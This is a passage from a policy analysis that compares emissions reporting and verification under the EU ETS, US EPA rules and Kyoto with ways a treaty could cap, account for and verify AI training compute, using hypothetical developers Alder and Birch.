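Data for AI training is far easier to move than steel. The 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B take up about 62 terabytes at four bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 14 hours. The finished model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which the same connection can carry in 11 minutes. A few cargo aircraft could even move 25,000 H100s, which weigh about 400 tonnes in servers of eight.

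Finding a building with enough power is harder. The 50,000 chips at Site 1 need at least 50 megawatts, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. Existing capacity is concentrated in a few countries. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and China 25%. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which covered only a minority of the world's capacity, about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. If both countries joined a treaty, developers would at first have few large sites to move to.

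Skilled staff are also concentrated. In a 2022 sample of leading AI researchers by the think tank MacroPolo, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. This concentration makes it harder to move a whole company but does little to stop companies from training models abroad, because engineers can run a distant data centre from their usual office.

The low leakage rates for steel are weak evidence about compute, especially in the long run. A steelworks can pay a carbon price and keep producing, but a developer under a hard cap with no spare allowances can't do more training at home at any price. It could therefore gain the full value of the extra training by moving.

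### Hosting, renting and relabelling

Suppose country X's national cap forces Alder to halve its training at Site 1, a cut of 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder then rents 20,000 similar chips for 100 days in a country outside the treaty. They perform 6.912 × 10^25 FLOP, so the leakage rate is 80%. Building a new site abroad would have the same effect but take longer. If the rented chips were previously used to answer customers' prompts, the host country's total compute might not change, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for.

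The rented chips would still count toward a limit on Alder itself, because Alder directs the jobs. Alder could escape that limit only by hiding its role or moving the company. Chip export controls, such as those in the abandoned AI Diffusion rule, can also restrict the capacity available to rent.

Prices can cause leakage even if no developer moves. If a cap makes developers in treaty countries buy fewer chips, chips become cheaper or easier to get elsewhere, much as coal gets cheaper when regulated countries burn less of it. An import rule for AI models wouldn't prevent this.

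A developer can relabel training as inference without using any foreign chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. If generating them took three quarters of the operations at Site 3 and Alder logged those operations as inference, the site's reported training would fall from 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.16 × 10^25. As with California's hydropower, the cut would exist only on paper, because the chips would be doing the same work as before.

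Requiring Alder to prove which operations weren't training would limit this. It could show billing records for the prompts it answered, along with evidence that it didn't train on the answers. If it did train on customers' conversations, the same operations would have both served customers and contributed to training, and the law would have to specify whether they count.

A cap on training could also lead developers to run finished models for longer on each question. This is a real change in how they use chips, so better labels wouldn't prevent it. A limit on all compute would prevent it but would also restrict ordinary use of AI.

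Regulators could copy free allocation and give extra allowances to developers that threaten to leave. If X gave Alder another 6.912 × 10^25 FLOP, the training would stay where inspectors could see it. But Alder would do just as much training as if it had moved, and other developers would have a reason to make the same threat.

### An import rule for AI models

A treaty could instead limit which models developers may sell in member countries. The EU's AI Act already applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they trained them. Suppose X and Y allow sales only of models trained with at most 10^26 FLOP, and Alder moves its entire run of 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP to a country outside the treaty. Alder could not sell the model in X or Y, which removes much of the commercial reason for moving.

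Alder could respond by shuffling, which here means training a smaller model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP for X and Y and selling the large one everywhere else. If the small model learned from the large one's answers, counting the large model's compute would bring the small model's total to 4.356 × 10^26 FLOP, and X and Y would reject it. If Alder trained the small model independently, it would pass, and the large model would still exist. X and Y could close this gap by making access depend on the largest model that a developer and its affiliates have trained anywhere. The EU's border charge has no such condition, since it applies to the goods that cross the border.

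The rule would also depend on declarations that officials can't check by examining the model. The border charge allows default values when a producer lacks its own data, but these can be too lenient. Neder calculates that a company exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026 may find it cheaper to use the defaults than to report actual emissions. A default that assumes peak speed, like the one for missing logs, would avoid this because it would assign Alder's three sites 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times their actual total. Compute on an unregistered cluster would still go uncounted.

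Even a well-enforced import rule affects only developers that want to sell in X and Y. A military laboratory outside the treaty would lose nothing, and neither would a company with enough customers at home. People in X and Y could also download models that developers publish for free, and the use of those models elsewhere could still harm people in X and Y. An import rule could therefore discourage companies like Alder from moving, but it couldn't replace persuading the countries with large data centres to join the treaty.

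## Reconciling site, company and national totals

An unregistered cluster escapes both a training cap and an import rule. An authority can find it only by comparing the reports it receives with records from another source. Governments already do this for emissions, and the totals often differ.

### Why site reports don't add up to a national inventory

Most industrial sites in the United States have to report only if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). A hundred dairies that emit 10,000 tonnes each therefore add a million tonnes to the country's emissions without filing a report. Owners don't file reports for their cars, cattle or home boilers either.

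Reports can also overlap. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received data from over 8,000 facilities and suppliers for 2023, covering roughly 85 to 90% of national emissions. The share is this high because fuel suppliers report the emissions that their customers will produce by burning the fuel. If a refinery sells oil to a paper mill, both may report the same emissions.

Site reports and inventories also sort emissions differently. A steelworks reports all emissions inside its fence, while the inventory may list its furnaces under industry and its power station under electricity. The conversion factors can differ too. Sites used a methane GWP of 25 until the 2024 reporting year, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, but the national inventory had already moved to 28. For 2022, a landfill's methane therefore counted for 12% more in the inventory than in the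 landfill's own report.

The American inventory starts mainly from national statistics on energy and farming. EPA's *GHG Emissions by Industry* (2015) explains that these statistics cover every source but usually can't show which site or region the gas came from. Compilers therefore use the site reports to improve particular categories. According to EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024), the reports contain measurements from individual plants, along with activity data and emission factors that are better than national averages. Compilers also use the reports for quality checks, and EPA (2023) stresses that the inventory must still cover the whole country. For landfills, compilers have added up the emissions in the site reports and raised the total by about a tenth to allow for landfills that don't report.

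### The comparison the EU requires

Every EU government must compare its inventory each year with the verified emissions of its installations, category by category. It reports the verified emissions as a percentage of the inventory figure and comments on the result. The table shows how this might look for an invented country.

| Category | Inventory (million tonnes) | Installations (million tonnes) | Ratio | Explanation |
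|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement kilns | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% | Every kiln needs a permit |
| Food and drink | 3.0 | 1.2 | 40% | Many factories have less than 20 megawatts of boilers |
| Iron and steel | 5.0 | 6.0 | 120% | The inventory lists some of the gas under electricity |

The low ratio for food and drink is not a concern, but a jump to 60% in a year when no factory opened would be. The 120% ratio needs an explanation at once, because installations can't emit more than their whole category. In this case, the steelworks sent waste gas to a power station, which burned it and released a million tonnes of CO2. The ratio falls to 100% once the compilers list those tonnes under the same heading in both columns.

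Governments also have to compare the fuel use behind their inventories with the energy statistics they send to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They must explain any difference of more than 2% in total fossil fuel consumption.

A close match can be misleading, because many compilers copy installations' figures into the inventory. If the cement works in the table all used the same faulty emission factor, the ratio would still be 100%.

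### The American programme since the 2025 proposal

In September 2025, the Trump administration proposed ending most of the US site reports. Under the plan described in EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), 46 source categories would permanently stop reporting. In the oil and gas industry, local gas distributors would also stop permanently, while the other nine segments would stop until the 2034 reporting year.

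The proposal was still under consideration in October 2026, when the EPA postponed the deadline for 2025 reports a second time, to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). Sites are therefore still legally required to report, but a final rule could end that requirement for many of them before they file anything for 2025.

EPA expects the proposal to save $303 million a year, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtained agency records through a freedom of information request. But several large oil and gas companies and trade groups asked EPA to keep the programme because investors and customers want figures from a source they accept. They also lobbied for looser methane rules. In a 2025 briefing, EPA staff warned that inconsistent state inventories would lead to double counting and gaps. Some states are already expanding their own reporting rules, according to Beveridge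 & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

The national inventory has stopped too. CBS News reported in *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* that EPA failed to publish it in 2025, for the first time in nearly 30 years. A University of Maryland team published a replacement on 15 April 2026, the traditional publication date, according to Chemnick (2026) in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*. Waste Dive reported that the replacement put gross US emissions in 2024 at 6,205.3 million tonnes of CO2e. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), in *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, kept the results comparable with EPA's earlier inventories but stated that theirs is not an official submission. A university can keep producing national statistics for a while, but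 it has no authority to make facilities such as refineries report their data.

### China's missing 1.4 billion tonnes

China publishes energy statistics for the whole country and for each province. In 2012, Dabo Guan and colleagues used both sets to calculate China's CO2 emissions for 2010. The national statistics gave about 7.7 billion tonnes, while the provincial ones added up to about 9.1 billion. The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes was more than Japan emitted that year.

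Guan and colleagues traced most of the gap to coal, particularly the amounts recorded for coal washing and manufacturing. National and provincial statisticians covered small mines and factories differently, and two provinces could both count coal that moved between them. Provincial officials also had a motive to overstate output, since their careers depended partly on economic growth.

After an economic census in 2013, the national office raised its own figures for past coal use by up to 17% for some years, which closed part of the gap with the provinces' higher totals. Zhu Liu and colleagues then tested Chinese coal and reported in 2015 that its emission factors were on average 40% below the IPCC's default values. They concluded that China had used about 10% more energy than the national statistics showed, but had emitted 14% less CO2 in 2013 than other prominent inventories estimated. Comparing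 the national and provincial energy statistics could not have revealed the error in the emission factors, because Guan and colleagues had to apply the same factors to both. In 2022 the government published a plan for a single accounting system with common methods for the country and its provinces.

### Checking reports against the air

Some checks don't depend on anyone's report. They work best for fluorinated gases, which factories make for uses such as refrigeration. Many have almost no natural sources, so nearly everything in the air came from industry. Scientists can calculate global emissions from two quantities:

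emissions = yearly rise in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down in a year

Suppose the air holds 400,000 tonnes of a gas that lasts 200 years on average, so about 2,000 tonnes break down each year. If the amount in the air rises by 14,000 tonnes in a year, factories and equipment must have released about 16,000 tonnes.

These numbers are close to the real ones for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. China and India, the main producers, announced programmes to destroy it, which should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in 2020 that emissions had risen to a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. At a GWP of 12,400, that is 197 million tonnes of CO2e. The global calculation shows that the expected cut didn't happen, but not which factory released the gas.

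Scientists assign emissions to a country by combining readings from several stations with models of the wind. Daniel Say and colleagues did this for Britain's emissions of HFC-134a, a gas used in car air conditioning. They found in 2016 that the official figure for 2010 was almost twice as high as the air measurements implied, probably because the inventory's compilers had overestimated how often garages refilled cars' air conditioning. The error made Britain's emissions look worse, so it is unlikely to have been deliberate.

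Methane is harder because wetlands, cattle and landfills also release it. Aircraft sensors can isolate emissions from oil and gas sites by detecting individual plumes above them. Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined nearly a million of these measurements from six American regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. The sensors miss small leaks, so the researchers used a simulation to estimate those and added them to the total.

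Their results, published in *Nature* in March 2024, put average losses at 2.95% of gas production, about three times the rate of roughly 1% implied by the official inventory. Losses in the six regions ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all emissions from wells. An inventory that multiplies the number of wells by an average emission factor will miss much of this if the factor is based on equipment in normal working order. The six regions don't represent the whole country, so tripling the national total wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

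EPA had changed its inventory after earlier evidence of this kind. In 2016 it raised its estimate for gathering stations, which collect gas from wells, after researchers measured leaks at more than a hundred of them, and in 2022 it added well blowouts. But it published its last inventory in April 2024, a month after Sherwin's study, and did not adopt the higher loss rate. Instead, a new rule in May 2024 required companies to include very large leaks in their site reports from 2025. One industry consultant predicted that some companies' figures would rise four to tenfold, while another expected an increase of about 16%, according to the National Security Archive. The 2025 reports that could show which prediction was closer are among those EPA has postponed.

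Satellites extend the check to countries that do not allow survey flights. In 2023, Lu Shen and colleagues used satellite data to estimate that the world's oil and gas industry emitted 30% more methane than governments had reported to the UN.

### A balance sheet for chips

Computing leaves nothing in the air, so inspectors can't measure last year's operations afterwards. The closest equivalent is a balance of the chips that could have performed them. An authority starts with the number of chips manufacturers have produced, subtracts those that owners have scrapped, and tries to locate the rest. It can then estimate how much training they did:

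training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × (total time − idle time − inference time)

This is the hardware formula for a single site, applied to a whole company or country.

Suppose a country has a million chips like Alder's, and an authority estimates that over 100 days they spent 10% of their time idle, 60% on inference and 30% on training. At 40% utilisation, the training comes to 1.037 × 10^27 FLOP. If inference took only 55% of the time, training took 35% and the total is 1.21 × 10^27 FLOP. The difference is 1.728 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Alder's whole run at Site 1. An authority can therefore count every chip correctly and still miss a very large training run if it relies on a rough estimate of inference.

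The count is still far from perfect. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier chips, but it found no owner for 4.5 million of them. Outsiders usually have to infer sales from manufacturers' revenue and estimated prices. If they think a chip costs 10% more than it does, they will estimate 9% too few chips. An error of 10% in the world total is about 2 million chips, or twenty times as many as Alder uses. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about where chips are. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

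Governments could do much better than outsiders. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record serial numbers at relatively few factories, whereas coal statisticians have to track thousands of mines. Erben and colleagues also suggest monitoring large clusters to find undeclared runs. An electricity meter could help, since a hidden cluster the size of Site 3 would need at least 25 megawatts. The meter couldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering questions, though.

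The lower the cap, the more accurate the balance has to be. About 290 of Alder's chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Applied to Alder's 100,000 chips, the EU's 2% tolerance for fuel would allow 2,000 to go unaccounted for, and those could perform nearly seven times the ceiling in the same period. They would matter much less under a yearly cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

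### The completed ledger

The ledger for Alder and Birch needs one row for each site. In this table, the operator runs the building and machines, and the user decides which jobs the chips run. We assume that Birch is the operator at Site 3.

| Site | Owner | Operator | User | Country | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Alder | Alder | Alder | X | 1.728 × 10^26 |
| Site 2 | Birch | Birch | Alder | Y | 8.64 × 10^25 |
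| Site 3 | Alder 40%, Birch 60% | Birch | Alder | Z | 8.64 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | | | 3.456 × 10^26 |

To get company totals, the authority groups the rows by user. For national totals, it groups them by country.

| Account | Entries (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1.728 × 10^26, 8.64 × 10^25 and 8.64 × 10^25 | 3.456 × 10^26 |
| Companies | Alder 3.456 × 10^26, Birch 0 | 3.456 × 10^26 |
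| Countries | X 1.728 × 10^26, Y 8.64 × 10^25, Z 8.64 × 10^25 | 3.456 × 10^26 |

The totals agree because each operation appears in only one row and each row has one user and one country. They would still agree if Alder had supplied every number and all of them were too low. Comparing the totals is a test of accuracy only if the entries come from different parties. Alder should report its jobs, Birch should report its customers' chip-hours, and the host countries should report the chips that inspectors counted.

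### Twenty thousand chips without a site

Now suppose the manufacturer's sales records show 120,000 chips delivered to Alder and Birch, while the three sites account for only 100,000. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, the other 20,000 could have performed:

20,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.912 × 10^25 FLOP

That is a fifth of the reported total, and none of the three accounts includes it. The figure is only a starting point, because the true amount could be anywhere from zero, if the chips were never used, to 1.728 × 10^26, if they ran at peak speed throughout.

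The authority should begin with the records, because it can check them with few resources and without accusing anyone. It should match serial numbers to see whether the manufacturer listed a delivery twice, perhaps once when Birch ordered the chips and again when it passed them to Alder. It should also compare delivery dates with the 100 days of training and check that both sides count chips the same way. Some products combine two pieces of silicon in one package, which one clerk might enter as one chip and another as two.

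For the serial numbers that remain, the authority next has to find out who has the chips. Shipping papers, customs declarations and resale contracts should lead to a current holder or a scrapyard. Inspectors can then visit the warehouse and check the serial numbers on the chips. If the holder has installed them, the authority needs the address, the electricity records and the date someone switched them on. It should investigate what the chips did only after these steps, because job logs and customers' bills are the most sensitive records and take the longest to examine.

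These enquiries must be quick, because if all 20,000 chips were working on one run, they would pass the draft treaty's ceiling in about a day and a half. The authority should give the companies a few days to produce the papers and, at the same time, ask electricity companies about any new connection of around 20 megawatts.

Suppose the enquiries produce these answers:

| Finding | Chips | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Training to add |
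|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer listed the delivery twice | 4,000 | 1.38 × 10^25 | None |
| Still boxed in Birch's warehouse | 7,000 | 2.42 × 10^25 | None |
| Answering prompts for Birch's customers in Y | 3,000 | 1.04 × 10^25 | None, if the logs confirm it |
| Delivered to Birch in Y, then untraced | 6,000 | 2.07 × 10^25 | 5.18 × 10^25, at peak speed |

The ledger still needs a row for the 3,000 chips in Y, showing zero training compute, so that inspectors know where to find them next year. Birch can't account for the last 6,000 chips, so the authority should assume they ran at peak speed and enter 5.18 × 10^25 FLOP under "site unknown", with Birch as the company and Y as the country. All three totals then rise to 3.97 × 10^26 FLOP. If Birch later shows that it sold the chips to another developer before the 100 days began, the authority can replace the assumed figure with that developer's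 actual use and correct the company and country in the same row.

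## Verifying reports and penalising false ones

Comparing independent totals can show that chips or tonnes of emissions are missing, but someone still has to check whether each report is accurate. In the EU's emissions trading system, verifiers check every installation's report once a year. Under the Kyoto Protocol, teams of foreign experts reviewed national inventories.

### An EU verification, step by step

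Under European Commission guidance, the operator of an installation hires its own verifier. The verifier, usually a company, needs accreditation from a national body, which tests whether it has the skills for the operator's industry and then monitors its work. According to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), there were 94 accredited verifiers for 8,704 installations in 2024.

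The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets out the steps. Take the gas-burning plant that reported 26,928 tonnes of CO2. The verifier first reads its permit, monitoring plan and earlier reports. It then carries out a risk analysis, looking for places where a large error could enter the figures. A meter might drift, for example, or a clerk might mistype a reading. Auditors often write the overall risk as a product:

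verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises, control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too. For example, if inherent risk is 50%, control risk is 40%, and the verifier accepts at most a 5% chance of approving a seriously wrong report, detection risk can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 25%. The regulation requires an acceptably low risk but doesn't give a number.

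This calculation helps the verifier decide how much data to sample. If one of the plant's twelve monthly gas readings is wrong, checking nine of them gives a 75% chance of finding it. The verifier traces each sampled figure to its source, compares it with outside records such as the supplier's invoices, and repeats the calculation behind it. If the verifier finds an error, the operator has to explain the cause, and the verifier decides whether to enlarge the sample.

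The verifier also visits the site to inspect the meters, interview staff and look for boilers missing from the monitoring plan. It can skip the visit at some simple sites, such as those that burn only natural gas and use an officially regulated meter, but it must still visit them in its first year and at least every third year after that.

Before the verifier signs, a reviewer from outside the team checks the file. The verifier then gives one of four opinions: the report is satisfactory, it contains serious errors the operator hasn't corrected, there was too little evidence to judge it, or departures from the monitoring plan make the figures too unclear. If the report isn't satisfactory or never arrives, the authority estimates the emissions itself.

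### Reasonable assurance and materiality

A satisfactory opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" that the report contains no material misstatement. The European Commission's guide to an earlier version of the rules, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), contrasts this with limited assurance. There, the auditor says only that it has noticed nothing to suggest a serious error, and it may not have tested the operator's controls.

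An error is normally material if it exceeds 5% of the reported total, or 2% for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. Several smaller errors can add up to a material one.

| Site | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Threshold | Material error (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 26,928 | 5% | 1,346 |
| Cement works | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| Large power station | 5,000,000 | 2% | 100,000 |

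At €80 per allowance, an error of 100,000 tonnes at the power station is worth €8 million. The operator must correct every error the verifier finds, including those below this threshold. If the operator refuses, the verifier can treat even a small error as material because of its nature, for example if the error looks deliberate. The uncertainty that the measurement tiers allow doesn't count as a misstatement, so the threshold doesn't apply to it.

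Other rules protect the verifier's independence. A verification company can't verify a monitoring plan that it helped to write. A lead auditor who has checked the same installation for five years in a row can't check it again for the next three, but the company can keep the client and send someone else.

In 2024, national authorities rejected 37 verified reports from installations and suspended one verifier, according to the European Commission. Those numbers could mean that the reports were good or that few people checked them closely. Several countries analysed every report in detail, but Germany did so for 27% of reports and Sweden for 5%. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) describes a proposal from July, not yet law, that would simplify monitoring and verification for airlines and shipping companies.

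### The price of a missing tonne

An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each tonne not covered, and the authority publishes its name. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* says the penalty rises every year with inflation. Greenly, a carbon accounting company, puts the penalty at about €118 for 2026 and notes that the operator still owes the missing allowances after paying. In 2024, authorities imposed the penalty on 31 installations and 11 aircraft operators.

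The fixed penalty applies to surrendering too few allowances, not to filing a false report. Nordzucker, a German sugar producer, had surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, but the authority later found that the report understated its emissions. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the fixed penalty didn't apply and that national law had to provide a punishment. Eight countries in the system allow imprisonment for breaches by installations.

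False reports need heavier penalties because the operators who file them may not get caught. Hiding a tonne of emissions saves an operator €80. If the €100 penalty applied, an operator that was caught would pay €180 in total, the €80 it had saved plus the penalty. Cheating would therefore be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 44%. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be at least €720 a tonne to remove the profit.

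### Expert review under Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert teams reviewed national inventories. The UN climate secretariat chose the members from experts nominated by governments, and nobody reviewed their own country. If a team found a gap or a weak method, it first asked the government to correct the problem. If the government didn't, the team could substitute its own estimate, called an adjustment.

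Adjustments were deliberately conservative. Suppose a country left out a source that the team estimated at 1 million tonnes, with an uncertainty between 30% and 50%. For a year in which the target applied, the team would multiply the estimate by 1.12 and add 1.12 million tonnes. For the base year, it would multiply by 0.89 and add 890,000 tonnes, because a higher base would have raised the country's limit. In both cases, the country did better by supplying a good figure itself.

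Unresolved problems went to a compliance committee, whose enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading, as it did with Croatia. For every tonne a country emitted over its limit, the branch was supposed to deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's next limit.

In April 2008, Greece became the first country that the branch suspended. It had moved its inventory work from the National Observatory of Athens to a new team in 2007, and reviewers couldn't confirm that the new arrangements worked or that the staff had the necessary skills. Greece reorganised the work and submitted a new inventory, and the branch restored its trading rights in November. The committee got Greece to repair its accounts within seven months, but Greece wanted to stay in the system and the repair cost little.

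Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. It was on course to exceed its limit for the five-year target period by roughly 700 million tonnes, which would have reduced its next limit by about 900 million tonnes. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the target period ended. Canada faced no penalty, because the deduction could only have affected a later target, which it never accepted. Binding penalties would also have required an amendment to the protocol, which governments never adopted.

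A compute treaty could make withdrawal harder by keeping a country's obligations in force for runs that began before it left. The remaining members could also stop selling chips to that country, which would be a harsher penalty than losing the right to trade emission units.

### Who pays the verifier

A verifier paid by the operator it checks has a reason to be lenient. Evidence from China and India shows that this problem can be serious, although neither case closely matches the EU's system.

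In March 2022, China's environment ministry named four companies over false data in the national carbon market, which covered power stations at the time. It accused a consultancy of altering coal test reports and telling power companies to prepare false samples, and a laboratory of issuing unreliable results. The other two had verified data carelessly and reached wrong conclusions.

The market's rules had made falsification profitable. A power station that didn't test its coal had to assume 33.56 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, about 30% more than the IPCC's default for ordinary bituminous coal. A station that would report emissions of 5 million tonnes using the IPCC's figure had to report 6.5 million without a test, so a favourable test result was worth a lot of money. The ministry lowered the assumed value in 2022.

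Power companies paid for the consultancy's services, but provincial governments normally commission China's official verifications. Public payment therefore didn't prevent careless checks. Regulations in force since May 2024 forbid a company from preparing some emissions reports and checking others in the same province.

Better evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new rules:

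- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent staff repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

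The experiment changed four things together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. Repeat measurements are also harder for carbon, because staff in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within weeks, but nobody can go back and remeasure a whole year of CO2 emissions. The old Gujarat system was much looser than the EU's, so false reports are probably less common in the EU.

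The Gujarat result may be a better guide to a cap on single training runs. Like Gujarat's plants, a run either passes or fails, so a dishonest developer would report a figure just under the limit. The authority should assign verifiers at random, pay them from a levy on all developers and send a second team to repeat some of the checks. This would not cost much because there are so few large developers.

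China's experience is also a warning about default values. If the authority assumes that chips with missing logs ran at peak speed, developers have a strong reason to invent logs, so verifiers would have to check the logs at least as carefully as the gaps in them.

### Five ways to check a compute report

Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to verify training compute under the AI Act. The first two options in the table check runs that a developer has declared. The register and customer identification help find undeclared runs, and whistleblowers can help with both tasks.

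| Option | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent estimates | A total that doesn't fit the chips or the model | The developer supplies the data for both |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | The developer may own the cloud or use several |
| Register of large clusters | Places where an undeclared run could happen | Owners may hide a cluster |
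| Customer identification | Who is behind a large rental | Most providers' data centres are outside the EU |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Deliberate omissions | Someone has to come forward |

Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates as evidence of a breach. They suggest using energy consumption for a further estimate. But a developer could enter false data that keeps the estimates consistent. If Alder reported half the true running time of its chips and half the true number of tokens, the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates would still agree, at half the true total.

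Birch's records would expose this at Site 2. Cloud providers' billing and performance data can also suggest what kind of work the chips were doing. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. But the records usually give only an upper limit on the size of the run. Site 1 also has no separate provider to contradict Alder.

A register could draw on companies' announcements, compulsory declarations and chip sellers' records of large sales. Officials could use satellite images and energy data to look for clusters missing from the register, but Erben and colleagues would reserve this intrusive monitoring for developers suspected of persistent fraud. They compare customer identification to the rules that make banks find out who really owns an account. They leave open whether whistleblowers need more protection than the EU directive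 that already applies under the AI Act.

Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This requires no secret data, but better algorithms can give a model high scores with little compute, so a surprising score is a reason to investigate and not proof that a report is false.

### Confidentiality and legal access

An EU operator must let the verifier onto its site and provide the data behind its report. The verifier must keep what it learns confidential, but the authority can ask to see its working papers. The verifier can therefore examine commercial secrets that never appear in the published total.

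The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable routine. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, but Erben and colleagues point out that the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to check a figure directly. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments' help to obtain many cloud records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could, in the interim, voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to support their reports.

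Training logs are more sensitive than gas bills, since they can reveal a model's design, the experiments that failed and the date of the next release. A compute law could have verifiers read the logs on the developer's premises without taking copies. They would give the authority the total, their opinion and a list of unexplained differences. The authority's staff could check the verifiers' work by reading the file in the same place. The law would have to guarantee this access, because a developer with something to hide would not grant it voluntarily.

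### What is left to inspect afterwards

A verifier can still find good evidence of fuel use months afterwards, but evidence of past computing is weaker. For fuel, the supplier's invoices are particularly useful because the supplier wants payment for every tonne it delivered.

| Evidence | Emissions | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's bills | Fuel invoices | Electricity bills, and cloud bills for rented chips |
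| The operator's own data | Meter and chimney readings | Job logs |
| Equipment | Boilers and meters | Chips and their serial numbers |
| Product | Steel, cement or electricity sold | The finished model |

Suppose Site 1 uses a kilowatt per chip. It would then consume 120,000 megawatt-hours in 100 days. If Alder claimed that the chips had been switched off for half that time, the electricity bill would show that it was lying. But as with a hidden cluster, nobody could tell from the bill whether the chips were training models or answering prompts.

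The chips keep no useful record of last year's jobs. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that the technology wasn't ready. The finished model provides another partial check. An inspector could confirm that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens it processed in training. If Meta had claimed 7.8 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, the architecture-based estimate would have been 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, half the real figure.

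The job logs are therefore the main evidence, and the developer controls them. The authority could require a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would stop a developer from rewriting its logs before a visit, but it wouldn't prove that the original entries were true.

### Notice before a run and checks during it

A yearly check works for CO2 because the damage depends on total emissions, and an operator can make up for an error later. If a verifier finds 10,000 unreported tonnes in March, the operator surrenders 10,000 more allowances, which nobody else can then use. A yearly compute cap with tradable allowances could work much the same way.

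A cap on single runs is different because the forbidden model exists as soon as training ends, and its developer can copy it within minutes. Alder's 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just under seven hours. A report due the following March would arrive too late. The authority could order Alder to delete the model, but it couldn't be sure it had found every copy.

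A fine might not deter the developer either. Under the AI Act, a provider that gives the Commission false information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion might risk the maximum fine of €600 million for a model that put it ahead of its rivals.

Inspectors therefore need to know about a run before it starts. Erben and colleagues compare six possible moments for notifying the EU, from planning the data centre to the end of training. They recommend notifying when the developer commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then the developer has settled the model's design and can estimate the compute with high confidence. It should be able to give the authority the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely duration of the run.

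The AI Act doesn't require approval before training, so a few days' notice may be enough. A treaty that requires approval needs a longer notice period. Developers could send an outline one to three months ahead, when they know the rough size of the model and its training data, and confirm the details when they commit the chips. Training should not begin until the authority has replied.

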